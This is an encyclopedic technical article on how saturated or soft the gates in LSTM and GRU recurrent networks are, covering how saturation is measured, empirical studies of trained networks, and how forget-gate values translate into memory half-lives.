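# Unsaturated gates in LSTMs and other gated recurrent networks, and how far gate values can be interpreted

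## What gates in recurrent networks are and what they were designed to do

A gate in a recurrent neural network is a learned number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a signal inside the network. A value of 1 lets the signal through unchanged, 0 removes it, and a value in between lets part of it through. Two widely used designs, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) of 1997 and the gated recurrent unit (GRU) of 2014, use gates to control a memory that lasts over many steps. In trained networks, many gate values lie well between 0 and 1, where the common description of gates as switches that keep or drop information is much less obviously right.

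### Recurrent networks and the sigmoid

A recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time: the words of a sentence, say, or the characters of a file. Kyunghyun Cho's lecture notes *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) introduce the idea with a hand-written program that counts the 1s in a string. The program needs one stored number and one rule, which it applies to each symbol in turn, so it works on strings of any length. A recurrent network has the same two parts, except that the stored number becomes a vector, the hidden state, and the rule has adjustable weights. In its simplest form the rule is

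$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

where $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state from the step before, $W$ and $U$ are matrices of weights, and $b$ is a vector of constants called biases. The function tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1.

Training adjusts a recurrent network's weights using the gradient, the rate at which the network's error changes with each weight. Computing the gradient involves sending an error signal backwards through the steps of the sequence and multiplying it by a factor at each one. In the vanishing gradient problem, these factors are smaller than 1 in size, so the signal shrinks exponentially with distance and the network learns almost nothing from inputs far back in the sequence.

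Gated networks add a second ingredient, the sigmoid function:

$$\sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a}}$$

The input $a$ is the gate's pre-activation, a weighted sum that can take any value. The sigmoid maps a pre-activation of 0 to a gate value of 0.5, 2 to about 0.88, and 4.6 to about 0.99. No finite pre-activation gives exactly 0 or 1. A gate is saturated when its value is close to 0 or 1 (by a common convention, below 0.1 or above 0.9) and soft otherwise. The sigmoid's slope is $\sigma(a)(1-\sigma(a))$, which peaks at 0.25 when $a = 0$ and falls towards zero as the gate value approaches 0 or 1.

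### The LSTM and the GRU

Each LSTM unit carries two numbers from step to step. The cell state $c_t$ is its memory, and the hidden state $h_t$ is what the rest of the network receives. In the form that Li, He and colleagues (2018) give in *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training*, with the weight matrices relabelled to match the equation above, a step looks like this:

$$
\begin{aligned}
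f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g) && \text{candidate content}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t && \text{cell state}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{hidden state}
\end{aligned}
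$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so each unit has its own three gates. The forget gate multiplies the old memory, so despite the gate's name, a value near 1 keeps the memory and a value near 0 erases it. The input gate multiplies the new content before it is added to the memory. The output gate controls how much of the memory passes into the hidden state, without changing the memory itself.

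The GRU gets by with two gates and no separate cell state. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, defined it as follows, leaving out the biases:

$$
\begin{aligned}
r_t &= \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1}) && \text{reset gate}\\
z_t &= \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1}) && \text{update gate}\\
\tilde h_t &= \tanh(W x_t + U (r_t \odot h_{t-1})) && \text{candidate content}\\
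h_t &= z_t \odot h_{t-1} + \tilde h_t \odot (1 - z_t) && \text{hidden state}
\end{aligned}
$$

The reset gate controls how much of the old state is used to calculate the new content. The update gate then mixes the old state and the new content in shares that add up to 1. An LSTM's forget and input gates don't have this constraint. Both can be near 1, so the unit can add new content while keeping nearly all of what it already holds.

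Papers define the update gate in opposite directions. In the 2014 equations, a value of 0.9 keeps nine tenths of the old state. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015) swaps $z_t$ and $1 - z_t$, so a value of 0.9 replaces nine tenths of the old state. Cho's lecture notes also use the swapped form. Anyone comparing update gates across papers has to check each paper's state-update equation first.

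### One unit through three steps

In this example, a single LSTM unit starts with a cell state of 0.5, left over from earlier input. Over the next three steps, the candidate content is 0.8, −0.6 and 0.5. The task requires the unit to store the 0.8, ignore the next two candidates, and pass the stored value on at step 3. The table shows the unit first with every gate at 0 or 1, then with each gate close to 0.5 but on the same side of it as in the first case.

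| Gates | Step | Candidate | Forget | Input | Output | Cell state | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 0 or 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| At 0 or 1 | 2 | −0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| At 0 or 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Near 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Near 0.5 | 2 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Near 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

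When gates are exactly 0 or 1, words like "erase", "write" and "hold" describe the arithmetic exactly. Step 1 computes 0 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.8, which replaces the old content, 0.5, with 0.8. Steps 2 and 3 copy the 0.8 forward, and the hidden state at step 3 is tanh(0.8), about 0.66.

In the soft version, step 1 gives 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68, step 2 gives 0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × (−0.6) = 0.168, and step 3 gives 0.6 × 0.168 + 0.4 × 0.5, which is about 0.30. The result is the sum of 0.07 from the old content, 0.17 from the 0.8, −0.14 from the −0.6 and 0.20 from the last candidate. The 0.8 that the unit should have stored remains at about a fifth of its original strength, but the most recent input, which the unit should have ignored, now contributes more. Rounding each soft gate to the nearest whole number would recover the first version's gate values but would give a quite wrong account of what the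 cell holds.

(The forget and input gates in the table happen to add up to 1 at every step. A GRU unit with the same candidates, and with its update gate set to the listed forget values in the 2014 convention, would pass through the same memory values.)

### Protecting a memory that carries itself forward

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, designed the original LSTM, which had no forget gate, to address the vanishing gradient problem. In a recurrent network of sigmoid units, each backward step multiplies the error by a weight and by the slope of the sigmoid. That slope never exceeds 0.25, so any weight with an absolute value below 4 shrinks the error. Larger weights generally don't prevent this, because they push units onto the flat ends of the sigmoid, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows.

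Their remedy was a linear unit that feeds back into itself with a fixed weight of exactly 1. The value at the next step equals the value now, and an error signal travels back through it without shrinking or growing. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber called this loop the constant error carousel. In the notation used above, their cell state follows

$$c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

so the old memory always survives whole.

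A unit like that keeps its contents well in isolation, but connecting it to the rest of the network creates two conflicts. An ordinary weight leading into the unit has to let in a useful input at one step and keep out irrelevant inputs for the next hundred, so training pushes it in opposite directions. The weight leading out has to deliver the stored value when it is useful to another unit and, at other times, keep it from disturbing units that already work correctly. Each weight is the same at every step, so no single value can do both jobs. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber therefore introduced gates, whose values change with the context. The input gate protects the stored memory from irrelevant inputs, and the output gate protects other units from memory contents that are currently irrelevant.

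One of their experiments isolates the first kind of protection. The network had to predict the last symbol of a sequence from the first, 100 steps earlier. Two standard methods for training ordinary recurrent networks, backpropagation through time and real-time recurrent learning, failed in every trial. An LSTM with an input gate but no output gate succeeded in every trial, after an average of 5,040 training sequences.

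Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built the gates from ordinary sigmoids and described them as learning to scale errors appropriately, which is a matter of degree, although the same passage also says that gate units "open and close access to constant error flow", which suggests a binary switch. In a test on strings from a small artificial grammar, they gave the output gates initial biases of −1, −2 and −3, which correspond to gate values of roughly 0.27, 0.12 and 0.05. The purpose was to keep the memory cells' influence small early in training and bring the cells into use one after another, and mostly closed gates were enough for that. These starting values are weak evidence about where a gate should end up, but they show that partial closure was an ordinary tool for Hochreiter and Schmidhuber from the beginning.

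### Adding a way to forget

A cell that never loses anything has to be reset from outside. In the 1997 experiments, the experimenters reset all activations to their starting values after each sequence, but a continuous stream has no breaks at which to do this. *Understanding LSTM* (2019), a tutorial on the architecture, explains that the cell state then tends to grow linearly as the stream continues, until the cell loses its ability to memorise. The cell loses this ability because, once $c_t$ is large, $\tanh(c_t)$ in the output equation stays near 1 or −1 whatever the unit adds, and the slope there is close to zero.

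In *Learning to Forget*, Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000) replaced the fixed weight of 1 with the forget gate, so that a cell could learn to reset itself "at appropriate times". They created continual versions, without marked endings, of benchmark problems that the standard LSTM already solved. The standard LSTM and the other algorithms they tried failed on these versions, but the LSTM with forget gates solved them. The forget gate starts training with a positive bias, so its value is close to 1 and the cell behaves like the 1997 design until it learns when to forget. Most later work uses this version. *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (2015) calls the common combination of the 1997 cell, the forget gate and some smaller changes the "vanilla LSTM".

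The forget gate partly reintroduced the vanishing gradient problem that the LSTM was meant to remove. Along the cell state, each backward step now multiplies the error signal by $f_t$. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, describes the favourable case, in which a forget gate close to 1 lets the gradient pass through many steps without decaying. A forget gate held at 0.5 would cut the same signal to about a thousandth in ten steps. An unsaturated forget gate is therefore a drawback in a unit that has to store information for a long time.

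A forget gate can erase only part of the internal state, although the word "reset" suggests complete erasure. In *Biologically Plausible Speech Recognition with LSTM Neural Nets*, Graves, Eck and colleagues, including LSTM co-inventor Schmidhuber, describe the gate as scaling the internal state, and they give resetting it to 0 as one example. A gate value of 0.4 fits that description as a partial reset. Strictly speaking, every reset is partial, because the sigmoid never reaches 0. Even a forget gate at 0.05 leaves a twentieth of the old value. Several mild steps can also erase as much as one sharp one, since four steps at 0.5 leave only a sixteenth.

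### Switches made trainable, or valves

Later authors have described gates as binary more firmly than the original papers did. Karpathy and colleagues write that the LSTM's gates "are thought of as binary" and control whether a cell is updated, reset or revealed. They explain that the gates range smoothly between 0 and 1 to keep the model differentiable, meaning that the network's output has a usable slope with respect to its weights. Gu, Gulcehre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks*, say that gates were initially motivated as a binary mechanism but do not work that way in practice. Li and colleagues go furthest, arguing that the sigmoid mimics a gate for ease of optimisation and that gate values around 0.5 contradict the purpose of the design.

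Cho's lecture notes explain the reasoning behind this view using the GRU. A computer's processor reads and changes only a few of its registers at each instruction, whereas a simple recurrent network rewrites its entire memory at each step. Cho therefore begins with an update gate and a reset gate whose entries are exactly 0 or 1, marking which registers to change and which to read. But a function that jumps from 0 to 1 has zero slope almost everywhere, so the gradient provides no direction for adjusting the gate during training. To solve this, Cho lets the gates take any value between 0 and 1 and computes them with a sigmoid.

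Up to this point, Cho's lecture notes treat the soft gate as a concession to the training method. Cho then describes the gates as "leaky". They set how much of the old memory the unit uses and how much it replaces, whereas the binary gates only set which parts. This is a different function, and a network can use it. The notes are a teaching text, so they may not present the ideas in the order they were invented. The paper that introduced the GRU a year earlier has no binary stage. In it, Cho and colleagues compare the update gate to an adaptive leaky-integration unit, which moves part of the way towards its new input at each step, and they expect different units to learn dependencies over different time scales. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) compares the same gate to a mixing valve for hot and cold water, which training sets to the best blend of old state and new content. In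 this comparison, an intermediate value is a normal setting for the gate.

Li and colleagues consider a forget gate of 0.6 ambiguous, like a switch that training has left stuck between its positions. If the gate is seen as a valve, 0.6 is a definite setting, the share of the old memory that the unit carries forward. The jobs that the designers gave their gates do call for extreme values at particular moments, above all when a unit has to protect one value across a hundred steps. But those jobs don't determine what a gate should do the rest of the time, or in a unit with nothing to protect for that long, so a soft gate in those cases may be either a failure of the design or a use of it.

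## How saturation is measured and what trained networks show

To measure saturation, researchers run a trained network over some sequences, record the value $g_{j,t}$ of every gate $j$ at every step $t$, and summarise how often the values fall near the ends of the gate range and how often in the middle. Two summaries are common, and they can give quite different impressions of the same network.

### Counting gate by gate, or all values together

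Karpathy and colleagues summarise each gate separately. They call a gate left-saturated at a step if its value is below 0.1 and right-saturated if it is above 0.9. Over $T$ steps, gate $j$ then has two fractions:

$$L_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[g_{j,t}<0.1], \qquad R_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[g_{j,t}>0.9]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the bracketed condition holds and 0 otherwise. A saturation plot shows each gate as a circle, with $R_j$ on the horizontal axis and $L_j$ on the vertical axis. Because the two fractions add up to at most 1, every circle lies within a triangle. A gate that is soft at every step sits at the origin. One that is almost fully open at every step sits in the right-hand corner, and one that is almost fully closed at every step sits in the top corner. A gate that acts as a true switch, jumping between these two states with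 no steps in between, lies on the diagonal side joining those corners.

A pooled histogram, the method Li and colleagues used, shows how often each gate value occurs across all units and steps. Unlike the saturation plot, it shows the soft region in detail, but it doesn't record which unit produced each value. The table shows why that can matter, using two networks, A and B, each with four units observed for four steps.

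| Network | Unit | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | $L_j$ | $R_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 3 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 4 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 2 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 3 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
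| B | 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each of the four values occurs four times in both networks, so the pooled histograms are identical. But each gate in network A keeps the same value throughout, so four constants could replace the gates without changing anything, while every gate in network B takes all four values. The saturation plot distinguishes the two networks.

The saturation plot also does not distinguish a gate that stays at 0.5 from one that alternates between 0.15 and 0.85, because both sit at the origin. The thresholds are a convention, and the sigmoid does not change abruptly at them. It reaches 0.9 at a pre-activation of about 2.2, where its slope is 0.09, still more than a third of its maximum. A gate that stays at 0.89 therefore sits at the origin and one that stays at 0.91 sits in the corner, although they have almost the same effect on the signal.

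Both measures depend heavily on how widely the pre-activations spread. Suppose a gate's pre-activation is normally distributed with mean 0. With a standard deviation of 1, the gate is saturated at about 3% of steps and its histogram has a single peak at 0.5. With a standard deviation of 1.8, it is saturated at about 22% of steps and the histogram is nearly flat. With a standard deviation of 4, it is saturated at about 58% of steps and the histogram has peaks at both ends. So a network with soft gates and a network with nearly binary gates may differ only in the scale of their pre-activations.

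### Nearly binary gates above a diffuse first layer

Karpathy and colleagues applied their measure to networks that predict the next character of a text. They used two texts, *War and Peace*, with about 3.3 million characters of almost entirely plain English, and the source code of the Linux kernel, with its files shuffled and about 6.2 million characters long. They trained LSTMs, GRUs and ungated recurrent networks in four sizes, with one, two or three layers, where each layer above the first takes the hidden states of the layer below as its input. All weights started between −0.08 and 0.08, which put every gate close to 0.5, so any saturation had to come from training. The researchers then recorded the gate values on text that the networks had not trained on.

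In the second and third layers of the LSTM, the gates worked in a "nearly binary regime", often saturated on one side or the other. In the first layer, they clustered near the origin of the saturation plot. Karpathy and colleagues found this difference in all their models and say they struggle to explain it.

Their plots also show that several forget gates were right-saturated almost all the time, so their cells kept adding new content to a memory that hardly faded. Such a gate is saturated but doesn't switch, and its cell behaves much like the 1997 design. No forget gate was left-saturated all the time. That would have made its cell purely feed-forward, computing its output from the current input and keeping no memory of its own. No output gate was permanently open or shut.

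The GRU showed a similar layer effect. In the first layer of a three-layer GRU, the reset gates were almost never right-saturated and the update gates were rarely left-saturated. In Karpathy and colleagues' convention, an update gate near 0 keeps the old state, so they take this to mean that the layer runs in a feed-forward way and barely uses its previous state. The fractions alone don't establish this, because they measure only how often a gate is near 0 or 1, not its value the rest of the time. An update gate that never falls below 0.1 might stay at 0.3, and would then keep 70% of the old state at every step.

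The layer effect also appears in *Distributed Deep Learning Models for Wireless Signal Classification with Low-Cost Spectrum Sensors* (2017), which describes a two-layer LSTM that uses a radio signal's amplitude and phase at each step to identify how the signal encodes its data. With the same thresholds, all three kinds of gate in the first layer stayed close to the origin of the saturation plot, meaning they were rarely saturated. Many first-layer cells followed the rises and falls of the input, while activity in the second layer lasted longer. The result is independent of Karpathy and colleagues' work, since the network used different data and a different training recipe, including an initial forget-gate bias of 1, which corresponds to a gate value of about 0.73. The evidence is limited, however, because the plot covers a single signal of 128 samples.

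*Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) provides some indirect support. It measured how strongly each unit's activation depends on earlier text, but did not examine gates. In word-level LSTMs with either 650 or 100 units per layer, the second layer was more sensitive to earlier context than the first. The same was true of a GRU whose training was incomplete.

If the first layer deals with recent input and has little to remember, that would explain why few of its forget gates are near 1, but not why they are soft. A layer that doesn't need past information could hold its forget gates near 0, making them left-saturated. Soft forget gates instead keep part of the old memory at most steps, and no experiment has established why a first layer should do that.

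### The histograms from a translation decoder

Li and colleagues measured gate values in an ordinary LSTM network as a baseline for their own training method, which pushes gates towards 0 and 1. The network translates German into English, using a two-layer LSTM encoder to read the German sentence and a two-layer LSTM decoder to produce the English one. Li and colleagues ran the trained network on 10,000 sentence pairs from its training set and recorded the value of every input and forget gate in the decoder's first layer. They then plotted one histogram of all the input gate values and another of all the forget gate values.

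The paper describes most of the values as "around 0.5" in its introduction, but in the section on the experiment it describes the distributions as "relatively uniform", with no clear concentration. If the values were exactly uniform, only a fifth of them would lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and another fifth would be saturated. Four fifths would still be soft, so either description supports the claim that soft values dominate in this layer. Only the introduction supports the stronger claim that values cluster around the middle.

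Karpathy and colleagues found nearly binary gates in other layers but diffuse gates in the first layer. Li and colleagues also measured a first layer, so the two studies conflict much less than their summaries suggest. A histogram of the decoder's second layer would have tested this directly, but Li and colleagues don't show one. The comparison is also loose because one network reads characters and the other reads fragments of words, and one set of gates comes from unseen text and the other from training data.

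Pooling also obscures whether gates move through the whole range or each unit holds a nearly constant value, as in network A above, because both could produce the same histogram. Reporting figures separately for each unit would distinguish these cases.

### GRUs on arithmetic and lookup tables

The layer effect does not hold in every network. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained single-layer GRUs with 15 units to compute bracketed sums such as (10 − (5 + 3)), reading one symbol at a time. They analysed the best of 20 trained networks. In their convention, a right-saturated update gate keeps the old state.

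Some update gates were right-saturated for a substantial part of the time, and several reset gates were often left-saturated, which removes the old state from the calculation of new content. So a first layer can have many saturated gates, at least when it is the only layer. This may be because a single-layer network has no other layer in which to store information, but nobody has tested this by adding layers to the same network and measuring again.

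Most update gates in this GRU lay on one of the two axes of the saturation plot. A gate on an axis reaches only one end of its range, and when it leaves that end, it moves into the soft region. If gates worked as switches, they would lie on the diagonal.

A few gates were also right-saturated more often as the expressions got longer. A saturation fraction therefore depends on both the network and the sequences used to test it. Hupkes and colleagues found such statistics "not easy to interpret" and instead tested whether a simple classifier could recover a particular quantity from the hidden state.

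*On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks* (Baan, Leible and colleagues, 2019) makes a better-controlled comparison. Its GRU networks learned to apply lookup tables, each of which maps one three-bit string to another. Some inputs required two tables in succession. Five baseline networks learned from the correct answers alone. Five guided networks had the same architecture and data, but training also penalised them for attending to the wrong part of the input. Attention lets a decoder weigh different input positions at each step. On the hardest test, which used new combinations of tables, the baselines got between 0% and 6% of sequences right and the guided networks between 69% and 97%.

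The guided networks' gates were also more distinct, meaning that their circles lay closer to the axes. In the baselines, most update gates in both the encoder and the decoder were left-saturated, which in this paper's convention means that they kept the old state and rarely took in anything new. The guided decoders had some update gates that were often right-saturated and so let new content in. Baan and colleagues interpret this as selective intake of relevant input. They also describe circles away from the axes as gates that are rarely saturated, which is not quite right, because a gate at (0.4, 0.4) is saturated 80% of the time, split evenly between left and right. The more distinct gates in this study therefore kept to one end, but were not necessarily more binary overall.

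A second test supports the view that the guided gates responded to the input in an orderly way. Baan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify the current lookup table from the decoder's update gates. It was right every time for the guided networks and about 53% of the time for the baselines, even though the baselines also had many saturated gates.

### Saturated gates in a network that fails

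An experiment with binary weights gives a clearer case of saturation without useful gating. Ardakani, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Recurrent Binary/Ternary Weights*, wanted LSTMs that run on cheap hardware, so they studied networks whose weights can take only two values, one positive and one negative. The gates can still take any value between 0 and 1. BinaryConnect, an existing method for training with such weights, works for several other kinds of network but fails for LSTMs. To see why, they trained a 1,000-unit LSTM on the characters of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, once with BinaryConnect and once with ordinary weights, and compared the distributions of gate values.

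In the BinaryConnect network, the input and output gates let nearly everything through, the candidate content was close to 0, and the forget gate, as Ardakani and colleagues put it, could not decide what to let through. The trouble developed during training. The pre-activations of the input gate drifted until all of them were positive, and the gate's values gathered around 1. On a saturation plot, such gates would look perfectly crisp, in the right-hand corner. The network predicted text badly, needing 2.51 bits per character where the ordinary LSTM needed 1.39. (Lower is better.)

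Ardakani and colleagues propose batch normalisation as a remedy. It rescales each weighted sum to a standard mean and spread across a batch of training examples before the sum reaches the sigmoid. With it, the network with two-valued weights needed only 1.43 bits per character, and its gates could again control the flow of information, but the distribution of their values still differed from that of the ordinary LSTM. Evidently, two networks with the same architecture and task, and almost the same accuracy, can have different gate distributions, so a histogram from one trained network is weak evidence about which gate values the task requires.

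### Averages and time scales in more recent work

Later studies have mostly dropped the 0.1 and 0.9 thresholds. Many average a gate's values over steps, units or both, or convert them into a time scale, the number of steps for which a unit retains its memory.

*Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (2020) estimates each unit's time scale from its mean forget gate. In a word-level language model trained on the Penn Treebank, the time scales ranged from 0 to 150 steps, and more than 90% were under 10 steps, which corresponds to a mean forget gate below roughly 0.9. Most units were therefore not right-saturated on average, but their gates could still have been saturated at individual steps. For example, a forget gate that stays at 0.99 for nine steps and drops to 0.01 on the tenth is saturated at every step, yet its mean is 0.89.

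Five years later, *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) found a similar imbalance in a different setting. Most LSTM units had a time scale near 2 steps, while a few formed a long, slow tail. The paper treats this pattern as unique to the LSTM among the five gated networks it compares, which include a GRU. With enough training sequences, those few slow units were enough for the LSTM to learn dependencies across 768 steps, the longest distance tested. An average over the whole layer would have hidden them.

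The most recent measurements track gate values during training. In *The RNN Homunculus*, Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026) gave small GRUs and LSTMs sequences of 100 symbols and had them report whether two of the symbols, each a 0 or a 1, were equal. These two symbols came first and last in the test sequences. Every three epochs (passes through the training data), Fan and colleagues averaged the gate values over all units, separately for these two symbols and for the 98 irrelevant ones.

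When all training sequences had the same layout as the test sequences, the GRU stayed near chance on unseen sequences, and its average update gate didn't clearly distinguish important symbols from irrelevant ones. In another run, 40% of the training sequences had both important symbols among the last ten. That GRU reached 100% accuracy on the long-distance sequences at around epoch 60. Its update gate, which keeps the old state when it is near 1, was higher at irrelevant symbols than at important ones. These are single runs chosen as illustrations, but the contrast is informative because both used the same architecture and had the same rule to learn.

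The LSTM's forget gate likewise rose at irrelevant symbols. Fan and colleagues warn that its average isn't enough to tell whether the network preserved its state, because the input gate and the candidate content also change the cell. So they also measured how far the hidden state moved at each step, and found that it moved less at irrelevant symbols.

Averaging gate values over units can remove a signal entirely, because the average can stay constant when some gates rise and others fall. *Estimating the Conditional Forecast-Revision Scale in Sequential Models* (2026) tests whether the gates of a trained forecasting network indicate how much a new observation tends to change the forecast. The average retention gate had a rank correlation of about 0 with this quantity. A linear formula fitted to all 32 gate values had a correlation between 0.86 and 0.94 on held-out sequences, so the information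 was in the pattern across units.

The same caution applies to linear recurrent models. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) reports that write gates average about 0.5 at every model width, even though many tokens trigger strong writes.

### Layer, task, architecture and measure

Arithmetic on the two networks in the table above is enough to establish the effect of the measure, without further experiments. "Most gate values are soft" describes a pool of values. It doesn't imply that most units are soft most of the time, or that their gates fail to respond to the input.

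Among the properties of the network itself, layer position has the best-supported link to gate saturation. Two studies that used the same thresholds, one on text and one on radio signals, found diffuse gates in the first layer, and the histograms of Li and colleagues are consistent with this. The evidence is observational, however, and the single-layer GRU of Hupkes and colleagues shows that being first does not by itself make a layer diffuse. Having another layer above it may be what matters.

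The effect of architecture is harder to judge, because most studies measure either LSTMs or GRUs. The 2025 comparison of time scales is one of the few that tested both in the same way. *Memory Visualization for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks in Speech Recognition* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2016) also compared the two, but it examined the contents of memory and not the gates. On the same speech data, the memory values of LSTM units clustered around 0 and those of GRU units around −1 and 1. The GRU's memory changed more smoothly from one step to the next in higher layers, while the LSTM showed no clear trend. The two designs use their memories differently, but how much of that difference comes from gate saturation remains an open question.

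There is almost no direct evidence on how the task affects saturation. No study here changes the task while holding the architecture, depth and training method fixed. Karpathy and colleagues came closest by using two different texts, and the layer effect appeared with both. The differences between the translation, arithmetic and radio signal networks could come from the task or from anything else that differed between them.

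The best-controlled comparisons point to a fifth factor, how the network was trained. Guided attention, a share of easier training sequences, and batch normalisation in a network with two-valued weights each changed the gates on the same task. Performance also improved in all three cases, but the gates did not simply become more saturated. Ardakani and colleagues' batch normalisation moved the input gates away from 1, and Fan and colleagues' successful GRU differed from the failed one in where its gates were high and low.

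## Gate values as rates of forgetting

A forget gate sets how fast a unit loses stored information, so whether a value such as 0.6 is suitable depends on how long the unit must keep that information.

### From a gate value to a half-life

Suppose a unit holds the value $c_0$, takes in no new content, and keeps its forget gate at a constant value $f$. Every step multiplies the memory by $f$, so after $k$ steps

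$$c_k = f^k c_0$$

The half-life is the number of steps after which half of the value remains. Setting $f^k = 0.5$ and taking logarithms gives

$$k_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln f}$$

Many papers instead use the time constant, $T = -1/\ln f$. This is the number of steps after which about 37% (1/e) remains. The half-life is about 0.69 times the time constant.

| Forget gate | Pre-activation | Left after 10 steps | Left after 100 steps | Half-life (steps) | Time constant (steps) |
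|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.1% | practically nothing | 1 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 35% | 0.003% | 6.6 | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 90% | 37% | 69 | 99.5 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 99% | 90% | 693 | 999.5 |

A forget gate's distance from 0.5 is the wrong scale for judging memory. A gate held just above 0.9 counts as saturated, yet the unit loses half of a stored value in about seven steps and nearly all of it in a hundred. Raising the gate from 0.5 to 0.9 lengthens the half-life by less than six steps, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens it by more than 600. Large differences between low gate values have little effect on memory. A gate at 0.3 is soft and one at 0.05 is left-saturated, but both leave less than 3% of a value after three steps.

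For long memories, the pre-activation $a$ is a better scale than the gate value. Above about $a = 2$, the time constant is roughly $e^a$, so adding 2.3 to $a$ multiplies the half-life by about ten. The gate values for long memories are all just below 1, where the sigmoid's small slope makes them hard to learn.

In a trained network, forget gates change from step to step, and the product of their values determines how much of the memory remains. Ohno, Kanai and Ida (2022), in *Fast Saturating Gate for Learning Long Time Scales with Recurrent Neural Networks*, therefore calculate a unit's time constant from the geometric mean of its forget gate. The ordinary mean can be misleading. For the gate in the earlier example, which is 0.99 for nine steps and 0.01 on the tenth, the ordinary mean of 0.89 would give a time constant of almost 9 steps, but the geometric mean of 0.63 gives about 2.

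*Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* estimated time scales from the ordinary mean of the gate values. This mean is never smaller than the geometric mean, so the estimates may be too long but not too short. The finding that more than 90% of units had time scales under 10 steps would therefore still hold if the geometric mean were used.

The rate of forgetting also depends on what counts as a step. In a network that reads whole words, a forget gate of 0.9 keeps 90% of a stored value after one word. A network that reads characters takes about six steps to read a short English word and the space after it, so the same gate value keeps only 53%.

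### How stretched time leads to gates

Gates can also be derived from a requirement about how a network handles time. Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, start from a weakness of ordinary recurrent networks. Inserting a fixed number of blanks between the elements of a sequence can make an easy task impossible for such a network to learn, although the sequence contains the same information. They ask what form a network must have to handle stretched input as well as it handles the original.

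Their derivation begins with the ungated network, $h_{t+1} = \tanh(W x_t + U h_t + b)$. One can read this equation as a single step, one unit of time long, along a continuous process:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \tanh(W x(t) + U h(t) + b) - h(t)$$

Now suppose the input arrives at a constant fraction $\alpha$ of its old speed. If a new character arrives only every ten steps, $\alpha$ is 0.1. To respond to the slower input as it responded to the original, the state must also change at $\alpha$ times its old speed, so $\alpha$ multiplies the whole right-hand side. Converting back to single steps gives

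$$h_{t+1} = \alpha \tanh(W x_t + U h_t + b) + (1-\alpha)\, h_t$$

A leaky recurrent network keeps a share $1-\alpha$ of its old state at each step, so its memory lasts about $1/\alpha$ steps. An ordinary recurrent network is the special case $\alpha = 1$, so it cannot represent slower time scales.

In the general case, the input speeds up and slows down. Tallec and Ollivier describe this with a time warping, an increasing function $c(t)$ that gives the position in the original input at time $t$. The constant $\alpha$ then becomes the slope of $c$, which is the local speed. The network doesn't know this speed in advance, so it needs a learned function $g_t$ that estimates it from the inputs so far:

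$$h_{t+1} = g_t \tanh(W x_t + U h_t + b) + (1-g_t)\, h_t$$

The result is a gated network in which $g_t$ acts as the input gate and $1-g_t$ as the forget gate. Time never runs backwards, so $g_t$ must be positive, and the conversion to discrete steps is a good approximation only if $g_t$ is no larger than about 1. These two limits give the range of the sigmoid. The upper limit also means that the network can handle stretched time but not events that happen faster than its steps.

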